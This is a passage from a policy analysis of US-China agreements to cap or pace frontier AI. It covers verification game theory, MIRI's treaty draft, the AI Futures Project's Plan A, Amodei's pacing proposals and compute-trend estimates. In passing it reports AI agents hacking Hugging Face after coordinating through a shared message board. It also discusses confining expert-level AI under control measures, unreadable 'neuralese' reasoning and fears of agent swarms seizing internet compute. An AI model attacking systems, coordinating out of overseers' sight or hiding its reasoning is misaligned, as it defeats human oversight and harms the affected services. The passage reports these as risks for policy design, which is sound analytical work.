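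*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) derives a comparable time limit for an agreement on pace. In the model, safety research advances steadily, and developers can either keep their capabilities level with it or race ahead, which exposes everyone to a risk of disaster. Each developer sees its rival's internal progress only after a fixed delay, during which a cheat can build a lasting lead.

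If the risk is low, pacing fails however quickly cheating is detected. If the risk is high enough, pacing can survive any delay in detection, because racing is unattractive even if it goes undetected. At risks in between, pacing can hold only up to a maximum delay. With the profit and discount figures from one of their examples, and a constant risk once developers pass the safe level, that maximum is 0.09 units of time for a risk of 0.6 per unit and 0.61 for a risk of 0.9. Raising the risk by half therefore makes the tolerable delay about seven times longer, so rivals who fear the risk more can rely on slower inspection.

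Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster safety research favours pacing, because developers who keep level with that research give up less growth. They suggest using embedded evaluators to reveal progress before release.

The height of a limit also affects the calculation. A higher limit on warheads is easier to police, because one secret extra warhead changes little when two countries have a hundred each, but a great deal when both have none. With AI, a higher ceiling can be harder to police, because it leaves a country that cheats closer to the dangerous level.

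### Enough transparency, but not too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why countries don't let inspectors in everywhere, even though detection is so valuable. In its model, one state may arm in secret and another monitors it. Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, which the paper calls the transparency requirement. But inspectors also learn things that would help in a war or an arms race. If they learn too much, the monitoring state will do better by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal. The security requirement sets this upper limit on monitoring. A deal is possible only if the least monitoring that deters cheating is no more than the most that the inspected state can safely allow.

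The lower limit rises quickly as cheating becomes faster. In a simple example that ignores the cost of arming and the discounting of future payoffs, a secret programme has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, success is worth 50, and an exposed cheat loses benefits worth 10. The expected gain is 5, so the chance of losing those benefits must be at least half to deter cheating. Success would expose the programme, which accounts for 10 percentage points of that chance, so inspectors need to detect about 44 percent of failed attempts. If the chance of success doubles to 20 percent, they need to detect every failed attempt.

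In Iraq, the two requirements couldn't both be met. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow it. The inspections never reassured Washington, and this contributed to the 2003 war.

Coe and Vaynman also prove that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was cheating, some level of it would always make a deal possible, however great the temptation to cheat. The obstacle is that monitoring can also expose other secrets stored in the same place, which for AI include model weights, training methods and any military work that shares the building. An instrument that could confirm one fact about a data centre and reveal nothing else would help a treaty more than a larger team of inspectors.

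Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later placed AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, in a paper for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. AI's civilian and military uses are so intertwined, and often so alike, that checking one means exposing economic as well as military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example through distinct hardware or watermarks. That might help with limits on weapons, but it would not cap capability, because a civilian laboratory could still train a model as powerful as it liked.

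Unlike a general ban on military AI, a ceiling concerns the largest systems, which need a great many chips, so inspectors might not have to look at everything.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that rivals can restrain each other without a treaty. A country close to superintelligence would threaten every other country, either by dominating them or by losing control of the system. Its rivals would therefore have good reason to stop it. They would also be able to, because AI projects are vulnerable to spying, cyberattack, damage to power supplies and, in the last resort, missiles. A government that understood this would not try to race to dominance. The three call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after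 the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

In the compliance condition, sabotage raises L, because a cheat who is caught loses the project itself. It doesn't raise p, because a government has to notice a project before it can sabotage it. A government may also attack a harmless project by mistake. Sarah Kreps, in the collection, sees the greatest danger in a long period before AGI when countries are unsure how far their rivals have got. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang respond with a ladder of measures that starts well short of bombing. If the evidence were mistaken, spoiling a training run would still be a hostile act, but less disastrous than a missile strike.

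Governments would also adapt. Karl Mueller, another contributor, writes that a country could avert attacks on its AI projects by hardening and hiding them, threatening retaliation, or reassuring its rivals through openness. Hardening and hiding would weaken the threat of sabotage and also make a treaty harder to verify. Retaliation works poorly against covert attacks because the victim may never learn who was responsible. This secrecy makes sabotage tempting, but a government that can't tell an attack from an accident won't learn what its rival refuses to tolerate.

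James Fearon questions the premise, arguing in the same volume that AGI is unlikely to give any country a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, or a perfect defence against one. If so, fear of domination is a weak reason for attacking another nuclear power's data centres. Mueller's work suggests one reply: leaders act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. Another reply is that the risk of losing control of AI doesn't depend on anyone winning a war.

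Katzke and Futerman make much the same prediction, that states would see a rival's superintelligence project as grounds for military intervention, and count it among the dangers of racing. Their reading seems safer when the threat of intervention stands alone. The threat is more plausible as a last resort behind a treaty, and the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* (2026) includes a version of it in a mutual shutdown scheme. Even then, it makes Coe and Vaynman's problem worse, because an honest declaration of every data centre's location would also give the rival a list of targets.

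### What the models cannot show

All these results depend on assumed payoffs, and some change substantially when the numbers change. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent chance of catastrophe on surveys of AI researchers, but note that median forecasts of human extinction are often nearer 5 percent. If 5 percent is used in their formulas for evenly matched countries, the cost at which both prefer a mutual pause rises from about 1.6 to 2.9. The cost at which a country would pause alone falls from 8.9 to 5.2, though nobody has measured the cost itself.

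The value of coming first is just as uncertain. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a country might do well by coming second and learning from the leader. China has stayed close behind with far less computing power, which could mean that second place takes few resources and carries little disadvantage. If so, A − B is small and a limit is easier to keep. But China's record is in chatbots and coding tools, and it may not apply to a technology that could disable a rival's defences. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that risks which build up over time could create conditions for cooperation, though that too depends on how fast they build up.

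Most of the models also assume that both countries have the same beliefs. But the condition for a coordination game has to hold for each government separately, so Beijing putting c at 30 does not help if Washington puts it at 10. False alarms are missing as well. Coe and Vaynman assume that inspectors sometimes miss a violation but never accuse an honest state. If an honest country had even a 2 percent chance of being falsely accused each month, the chance of at least one false accusation within a year would be more than one in five. A treaty would not last long if the countries responded to every accusation by racing.

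Each country also contains several players with different interests. American presidents face elections, companies on both sides have their own reasons to race, and the officials who would run inspections may not share their leaders' view of the risks. In a 2026 book on arms control, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make agreement between adversaries possible. States that had relied on informal understandings may hedge by signing agreements with light monitoring, while those that had expected to be deceived may take a calculated risk on a deal with intensive verification.

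## Draft agreements and where they put the ceiling

If a crisis made both governments want a limit, they would have little time to design one and would probably start from an existing draft. The two most detailed drafts come from American research groups. The one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would ban large training runs. The AI Futures Project's draft would let capability rise under joint control, then hold it for years near the level of the best human experts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a slower pace, enforced mostly inside the United States. The two governments have gone no further than promising to set up a channel for AI incidents.

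### MIRI's ban on large training runs

The strictest design is the treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs need neither. The 10,000 H100s in the earlier worked example would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in just under three days.

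The ban's threshold is below the compute used to train some models that anyone can already download. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using these models, but no developer could train another at that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, and they think setting it too high would cause massive harm. They also expect methods to improve before any treaty takes effect, so a 10²⁴ FLOP training run would by then produce a more capable model than it does now.

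Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP in about 18 days, but would need about five years to reach the ban at 10²⁴.

Better methods would shrink that margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After three years at that rate, 16 chips could do in about ten weeks what would take them five years now. A single invention can also sharply reduce the compute needed. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it 7.2-fold.

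This is why the draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. It would ban research that makes general models more capable or undermines verification, but still allow work on narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, and governments would keep track of them through interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering. Inspectors at permitted training runs would also look for unfamiliar methods, which would be evidence of banned research.

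That last check catches only people who use their discovery in a monitored building. A government could probably hide twenty researchers even if it could not hide a large data centre, and the treaty would then depend on one of the researchers revealing the work.

An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement. The thresholds could change after the agreement took effect. Scher and colleagues kept the council small so that it could act quickly, but with two members, each would presumably have a veto. Either government could then block a lower threshold, even if methods improved despite the research limits and made one necessary.

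The penalties for a breach begin with diplomacy and sanctions and can escalate to other ways of disrupting a project. They look better suited to a third country than to the two founders. If inspectors caught the United States or China cheating, the council could hardly punish one of its own two members, and the other would have to choose between racing and sabotage.

The draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues would lift the limits when alignment research had a years-long record of solving its problems, experts agreed that the methods worked on superintelligence, governments had strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored project was ready to take over development. They think this could take decades. They accept that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections might leak secrets, and that governments could abuse the new powers. They chose to leave existing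 chips in use, which shortens the breakout time. If the parties scrapped the chips and the factories, a party that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild.

The draft concentrates on training, based on an assumption that may no longer hold: that existing models are safe enough to keep running. Scher and colleagues write that once a model can do a substantial part of AI research, a treaty would also have to control inference, by more invasive means. Ten months later, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. If he is right, a treaty signed today would need the controls that the draft was meant to avoid.

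### Plan A: a ceiling that rises and then stops

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. It is a year-by-year story about what the group thinks governments should do, with supplements on how the parts of the plan would work. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group deliberately wrote the American government as making wise choices, while China and everyone else follow their own interests.

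*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes first steps that resemble a milder version of MIRI's. Each country declares its computing infrastructure, the world pauses new training runs, and a long negotiation follows. The two governments then take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace the old ones through sales records and searches for large data centres. They move nearly all of them into "whitesites", licensed data centres that the other side may audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the project, reports an estimate that the search would find 98.5 percent of existing chips.

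That would take far better chip accounting than anyone has now. China has roughly two million H100-equivalents, so the missing 1.5 percent would be about 30,000. The gap between the low and high estimates of chips smuggled into China is more than forty times that number. Joint access to factory and sales records would narrow that gap, but the owners of the most important chips have already falsified the records.

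Plan A can tolerate some hidden chips, unlike a flat ban. Thirty thousand hidden H100-equivalents would exceed MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a day. Under Plan A, the monitored companies keep advancing, so a secret project has to compete with them using a tiny fraction of their computing power. Plan A estimates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

In the story, the governments begin raising a shared ceiling on capability in the early 2030s, at the same time and by the same amount. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek still train the models, and anyone anywhere can use the results. In the mid-2030s the ceiling stops at "top-expert-dominating AI", a term Rodriguez and Cox use in their summary of an interview with the project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo. Such systems resemble very able people but are cheaper and faster. Control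 measures would keep them confined while they worked on alignment. By about 2040 people trust AI enough to go further, but Rodriguez and Cox report that the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved.

Most of the rise in capability would come from adding chips, while governments held back new methods. The reasoning is that a hidden project can copy a leaked method but can't copy a data centre. Extra compute also lets developers use large models that reason in readable text. Without it, they might turn to smaller models that reason in "neuralese", strings of numbers that supervisors can't read.

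Plan A and the MIRI draft disagree most sharply about how long a pact could last. Astral Codex Ten expects a permanent halt to collapse, as most arms control treaties eventually have, and points out that hidden projects and better technology would erode it in the meantime. On this view, the parties should use the time they have to reach a safer position. The AI Futures Project's scenario treats a full shutdown, which it calls "Plan S", as a serious option. In comments collected by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, MIRI's president, Nate Soares, doubts that Plan A would work as written, because people working with AI on alignment are likely to settle on wrong answers. But he thinks it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to a shutdown. The record of past treaties is better evidence of how long a deal would hold than anything known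 about AI, because the answer depends on how governments behave.

#### Who decides when the ceiling moves

A moving ceiling requires repeated decisions, and Plan A has no formal procedure for making them. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think it is fine. American regulators want a ban, because nobody could rely on tests done before release if the model later changed. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

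The critical post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that an agreement should replace this kind of contest with rules, and that a government is unlikely to put its economy at a rival's mercy without knowing how the two would settle a dispute. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better procedure, and still thought that transparency plus bargaining would improve on the present. The reply is fair if the alternative is no deal, but the missing rule affects where the ceiling ends up. The more cautious government controls the ceiling if it stays in place when the two disagree, while the bolder one controls it if it rises unless both object.

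The same post raises the civil-liberties objection that running AI only in monitored buildings would make it easy for governments to read what people ask it. By the post's account, Plan A would guarantee deletion of users' data on at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, with a weaker, probabilistic guarantee on up to 100 million. The author who replied said the plan would still work if a much larger share of the compute were private and new open-weight models were allowed. If so, negotiators could drop two of the plan's least popular features.

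### What piles up under the ceiling

The most serious technical objection to Plan A is compute overhang: computing power builds up while the limit holds, and could fuel an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems faster and faster. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research group Forethought, compares the plan to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood.

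In Plan A, the world's stock of compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Each hundredfold increase is two tenfold steps, so an explosion would be about 25 (5²) times faster in 2033 than in 2030, and about 600 (5⁴) times faster in 2040. If it would have taken a year in 2030, it would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

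Under Plan A, companies may research new methods but must publish them, and the governments then decide which are too dangerous to use. These banned methods would also accumulate, and a country that broke the deal could use all of them at once.

These speeds are probably too high. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post pointed out that some research steps take a fixed time, so more chips won't speed up an experiment that needs a week to give a result. The hundredfold figure also assumes that compute grows about fivefold a year, but Epoch AI recently measured 2.6-fold growth. At that rate, three years would shorten a one-year explosion to about seven weeks, which still leaves two governments very little time to detect a breach, agree on what it means and respond.

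#### Destruction as the safeguard

Plan A anticipates the problem and proposes mutually assured compute destruction. American data centres would be located in a place such as Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada, within America's. The chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted "continue" messages from the rival government. If China detected a breach, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the American data centres, and the United States could do the same to China's. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base their deterrence scheme on much the same threat, but they expect rivals to find each other's weak points, whereas Plan A has both sides create them deliberately.

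Forethought doubts that the threat would work. Detection might take days, by which time a cheat could have copied its model weights to another site. A cheat could also prepare to defend its buildings and secretly disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips. But Forethought worries most that the other government would decide not to strike. The fear of retaliation that prevents nuclear attacks would here prevent the honest side from enforcing the deal, because the cheat could destroy its data centres in return. Factories and robots could quickly replace the lost chips, so both sides would have to destroy the factories and robots too, and with them most of the physical economy.

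On the compliance condition, the penalty for cheating would be enormous but hard to believe in. Forethought suggests letting reliable AI systems decide whether to bomb data centres, without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but it would also give AI a kind of military decision that people would otherwise make. If Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting is right, both presidents have said people should keep such decisions.

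Forethought leans towards stopping hardware growth and letting capability rise slowly through better methods. If the deal failed, the parties would then have much less hardware to use. They could also reverse course more easily, because adding chips later is simpler than persuading companies to destroy them. The AI Futures Project chose to let capability rise through hardware instead, because methods leak to hidden projects and may produce models whose reasoning people can't read. Forethought says it is unsure which approach is safer. Its case seems stronger at the start of a deal, when nobody yet knows whether inspectors can detect a breach within days. A treaty could begin with a limit on new chips and relax it once inspectors had shown they could detect breaches that quickly.

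MIRI's draft also has an overhang, because it tracks new chips but doesn't ban making them. Its research limits, if they worked, would at least stop banned methods from accumulating alongside the chips.

#### Would the parties sign?

Plan A gives China a reason to join that a simple halt does not. In the plan's scenario, by Forethought's account, China's share of the world's compute rises from 8 percent before the deal to 20 percent in 2040, while the United States' share falls from 80 to 35 percent. China also sees everyone's published methods. One Plan A author argues that the country falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, the leader was more willing to pause, but that pause did not help the laggard catch up.

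The features that attract China would put off the Trump administration, which wants to keep the US lead. Forethought shares some of that concern, since China would be much better placed to win if the deal collapsed, but it thinks Plan A reduces the risk of AI takeover by more than it raises the risk of China winning. China may also see no need for a deal. *Is it Actually a Deal?* describes it as a rising and confident power, ahead in robots, batteries and electricity, that may never believe an eight-month lag in AI threatens its survival.

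Other countries would have to agree as well. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, expects Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the countries hosting the data centres to bargain for security guarantees, exemptions and a share of the profits. A host country would be making itself a target for a foreign military strike. Mowshowitz quotes one reader who could not imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in Canada. Without host countries, the whole enforcement scheme would have to change.

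### Pacing: slowing down without stopping

Inside the AI companies, slowing development is a more popular idea than setting a ceiling. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 of their employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not propose a ceiling, but they wanted governments to be able to impose one, or at least a slower pace, if it became necessary.

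OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face that month. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the investigation found that OpenAI had been training models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board. In September, Amodei cited the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down; the other was how fast AI was now improving itself. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's computing.

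Amodei proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law now makes this difficult.
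3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the problem of verifying that they comply.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and regards them as the key to verifying any promise about pace. They would see what satellites could not, such as when a model finished training and what staff then used it for. But they depend on what the company itself can see. OpenAI did not discover its models' message board until after the attack, and an evaluator reading the company's records might have missed it too.

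In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei outlined a law for frontier developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would set a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that this limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic is starting with a 14-day wait and has delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks.

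In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the voluntary 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of self-improvement from a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, as in the proposed law, add up to between 12 and 18 months, which is within the "extra year or two" that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk. So the proposed law might meet Amodei's target, but the voluntary version would fall well short. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait.

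The law could also eliminate the American lead over China, currently estimated at three to eight months. Waits of 60 to 90 days would use it up in one to four generations if Chinese developers did not wait as well. Amodei opposes a halt partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he would keep the export controls while seeking coordination with China. That coordination is his third and least detailed step, and it has to succeed before the first two use up the lead. Nobody has proposed which evaluators a company such as Moonshot or DeepSeek would admit, or explained why Washington should believe their reports.

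A US-China wait would need different checks. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives the example of proof that a data centre is running finished models and not training new ones. That would help police a pause in training, but it would not show whether a company was obeying Amodei's speed limit, because a finished model can be used to help design its successor. To check that, an inspector would have to know what the model was being used for.

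The AI Futures Project criticizes the whole plan as too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead allows, and so probably requires an international deal. From the opposite side, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Scientific American quotes academics who doubt that self-improving AI is the turning point Anthropic describes, including one who complains of a "hype train".

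The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has taken up that disagreement in a two-part essay for Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's newsletter. The first part, *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, covers how seriously to take self-improvement and whether it justifies a slowdown, and the second covers policy. Smith thinks the biggest question in the pacing debate is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI. This is narrower than the question of how capable AI should become, because a rule against using models for AI research could still allow very capable models to work on medicine or engineering. It would restrict only the use that makes progress hardest to control.

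### Mutual warning without a cap

The weakest agreement would set no limits and would only have each government promise to tell the other when an AI system on its territory escaped control, attacked something or behaved in a way that might threaten both countries. The incident channel that the two sides agreed to set up in September 2026 is the beginning of such an agreement, and Amodei has welcomed it.

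The great advantage of an agreement to report AI accidents is that neither side has to give anything up. The two governments don't need to count chips, admit inspectors or settle who is ahead, and one that receives a false or late warning is no worse off than it would be without the agreement. For the same reason, the agreement can't stop a race, since a country could report every accident honestly and still train the most dangerous model in the world.

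Warnings might make a later ceiling easier to agree on, because a ceiling depends on both governments seeing a race as dangerous. If Beijing received prompt, detailed accounts of incidents like the Hugging Face attack, and Washington received accounts of similar Chinese incidents, their estimates of the danger might converge. Press reports already give Beijing some of this information about American incidents. Much less is public about Chinese ones, so Washington would probably learn more from a working channel than Beijing would.

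A more ambitious version would cover capabilities as well as accidents. Each government might warn the other when a model first passed an agreed danger mark, for instance by designing a successor without human help. Such a warning could get both leaders to negotiate in time, but it could also start a race, the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Without an agreed limit, the government receiving the warning would have few good responses, so a promise to report milestones makes more sense alongside an agreement about what happens next.

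### The four designs compared

| | MIRI draft | Plan A | Pacing | Mutual warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Training compute, unmonitored chips and AI research | Capability, new methods and the location of chips | How soon a new model may help to build the next | Nothing |
| Level | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, approval above 10²² | Rises from the early 2030s, then stops at top-expert level | 60 to 90 days in the proposed law, 14 days at Anthropic now | None |
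| Who may change it | A US-China Executive Council | The two governments, by bargaining | American lawmakers | The two governments |
| Response to a breach | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Destruction of the cheat's data centres | Domestic enforcement, with nothing settled for China | None agreed |
| When it ends | When alignment methods have a years-long record of success | When people can trust AI to go further, about 2040 in the story | When lawmakers repeal it | No end date |

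Governments could adopt several of these in turn, but proposals differ on the order. Scher and colleagues would reach their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. They warn against waiting too long, because more chips will spread and nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious. It would then negotiate either Plan A or a full shutdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would want the United States to resume as slowly as it could without losing the race.

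An American pause would be short unless China joined it. MIRI estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, while Plan A's monitoring equipment would take one to two years to get ready, according to Astral Codex Ten. A pause that began now would therefore have to become a deal with China before the equipment was ready, and the first inspectors would have to rely on cruder methods, such as guarding the chips.

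## Trend data: does a limit on compute hold capability down?

A limit on training compute holds capability down only if developers with less compute end up with less capable models. On the whole they do, but the limit would have to fall as methods improve, and estimates of how fast vary widely.

### How closely compute tracks capability

The cleanest evidence comes from models that one developer built the same way at different sizes, because compute is nearly the only thing that varies between them. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared two such families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. A single slope fitted both families across about four orders of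 magnitude of compute. It accounted for 91 percent of the variation within them, or 95 percent after correcting for how developers had divided compute between model size and data. Ten times as much compute corresponded to a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. However, two families are a small sample, and the curve levels off a little at the top.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 tests into one scale to compare far more models, 179 in all. Each doubling of training compute adds roughly the same amount of capability on this scale. The best models gained 0.55 units a year, about the distance from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to its GPT-5. The paper estimates that better methods alone would have added about 0.3 units a year if compute had stayed fixed, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. By its conversion into time horizons, a gain of 0.55 makes the tasks a model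 can do 7.6 times as long, and a gain of 0.3 makes them three times as long. On these figures, a flat cap on compute would slow progress a good deal but not come close to stopping it.

Compute looks more important in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), which analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Training compute explained 80 to 90 percent of the performance of frontier models, but only 32 percent of the variation across all models. Two models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold in compute efficiency. So a particular model's training compute is a poor guide to its capability, even though compute is a good guide to where the frontier lies.

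The frontier figure is probably too high. The top models in this dataset used nearly 5,000 times as much compute at the end of the period as at the start. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth for the most compute-intensive models at about fivefold a year, which comes to less than a hundredfold over the same period. Some of the measured effect of scale may come from which models happened to be in the data.

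### How fast the cap would have to fall

Algorithmic progress, which includes better data as well as better designs, determines how fast the cap must fall. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, it halves three times in two years. A developer limited to 10²⁵ FLOP could then build a model that would have taken 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at signing. To keep capability constant, the parties would have to cut the cap to an eighth, or 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

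The eight-month figure comes from a 2024 analysis of language models by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, and it is the basis for the threefold yearly improvement that MIRI's draft assumes. The analysis covers only pre-training up to 2023, and most newer estimates of yearly improvement are higher.

Whitfill and colleagues calculated the growth in time horizons that compute could not explain, and got a 3.5-fold yearly improvement. Ho and colleagues used a similar approach with their combined scale and got a sixfold yearly improvement. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho later gave a best guess of tenfold, which includes gains after pre-training. That guess is a judgement about a messy set of studies, and Ho says it might change from day to day.

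The highest estimate of algorithmic progress is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Aaron Scher tracked the least compute any model had used to reach each of several capability levels, and found that it fell about 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the trends. His overall guess is lower, at 20-fold. At the low end, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, added up the gains from particular inventions between 2012 and 2023 and could account for only 2.1-fold a year.

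| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range | Where a 10²⁵ cap must be after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | None given | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Halving every eight months | 2.8-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 1.25 × 10²⁴ |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 | 8.2 × 10²³ |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 1 × 10²³ |
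| MIRI | 60-fold | 2 to 200, around the guess of 20 | 2.8 × 10²¹ |

At Epoch AI's rate of tenfold a year, the cap has to fall a hundredfold in two years, compared with eightfold in the original example. After three years it would be 10²² FLOP, within reach of the 16-chip clusters that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored. At the eight-month rate, the cap would take more than six years to reach that level. Inspectors could then spend the first few years watching large data centres, whereas at Epoch AI's rate they would soon have to start looking for single racks of chips.

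The appropriate rate also depends on where the cap starts. If it starts below the compute of existing models, as in MIRI's draft, developers would be catching up with those models and could copy their methods or learn from their outputs. Scher's approach measures this kind of catch-up. If the cap starts at the frontier, developers have nobody to copy, and the lower estimates are more relevant.

A treaty could schedule cuts to the compute cap in advance, but a wrong guess about efficiency gains would make the cap too loose or too strict. Suppose the schedule assumes that training efficiency doubles each year, but it actually grows tenfold. After two years, the cap would allow models as capable as those that would have needed 25 times the original cap at signing. If the schedule instead assumed tenfold growth and efficiency only doubled each year, the cap after two years would be 25 times lower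 than necessary and would block a lot of harmless work.

Frequent reviews would be safer, though measurements of progress are noisy. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test whether their scale could detect a sudden doubling in the speed of progress. Under realistic conditions it detected the doubling within two or three months, but it also gave a false alarm in 38 percent of the simulations where the speed had not changed.

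In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that a cap would stop working altogether if, for example, one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett, who works at MIRI, thinks governments would probably need research limits like those in MIRI's draft to restrain AI for more than a few months.

### Capability that a training cap can miss

#### Reinforcement learning

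A cap at GPT-4.5's training compute would have allowed GPT-5. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less compute in total because OpenAI focused on training a smaller model further after pre-training. GPT-5 still scored 0.56 units higher than GPT-4.5 on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, which is about a year of frontier progress.

Epoch AI also compared conventional models with early reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. On science and mathematics tests, this training improved results about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have. Nobody outside the companies knows how fast such gains are still growing, because developers publish too little about the compute they use for reinforcement learning.

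The remedy is to count all the compute that goes into a model over its lifetime. That includes the compute used to generate its attempts during reinforcement learning and any used by another company to train it further. A rule that covered only pre-training would give developers a reason to move compute to the next stage, as OpenAI did for commercial reasons.

#### More computation in use

Part of that tenfold gain comes from running the finished model for longer on each problem, and the estimate does not separate this from the effect of training. Gundlach and colleagues note that reasoning models cost substantially more to run. The need for more compute helps inspectors, because if a dangerous result takes a lot of computation, only large clusters can produce it. Barnett points out that inspectors would already be monitoring those clusters under a treaty. The extra limit would either cap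 the compute anyone may use on a single task or require the most capable models to run only in monitored buildings.

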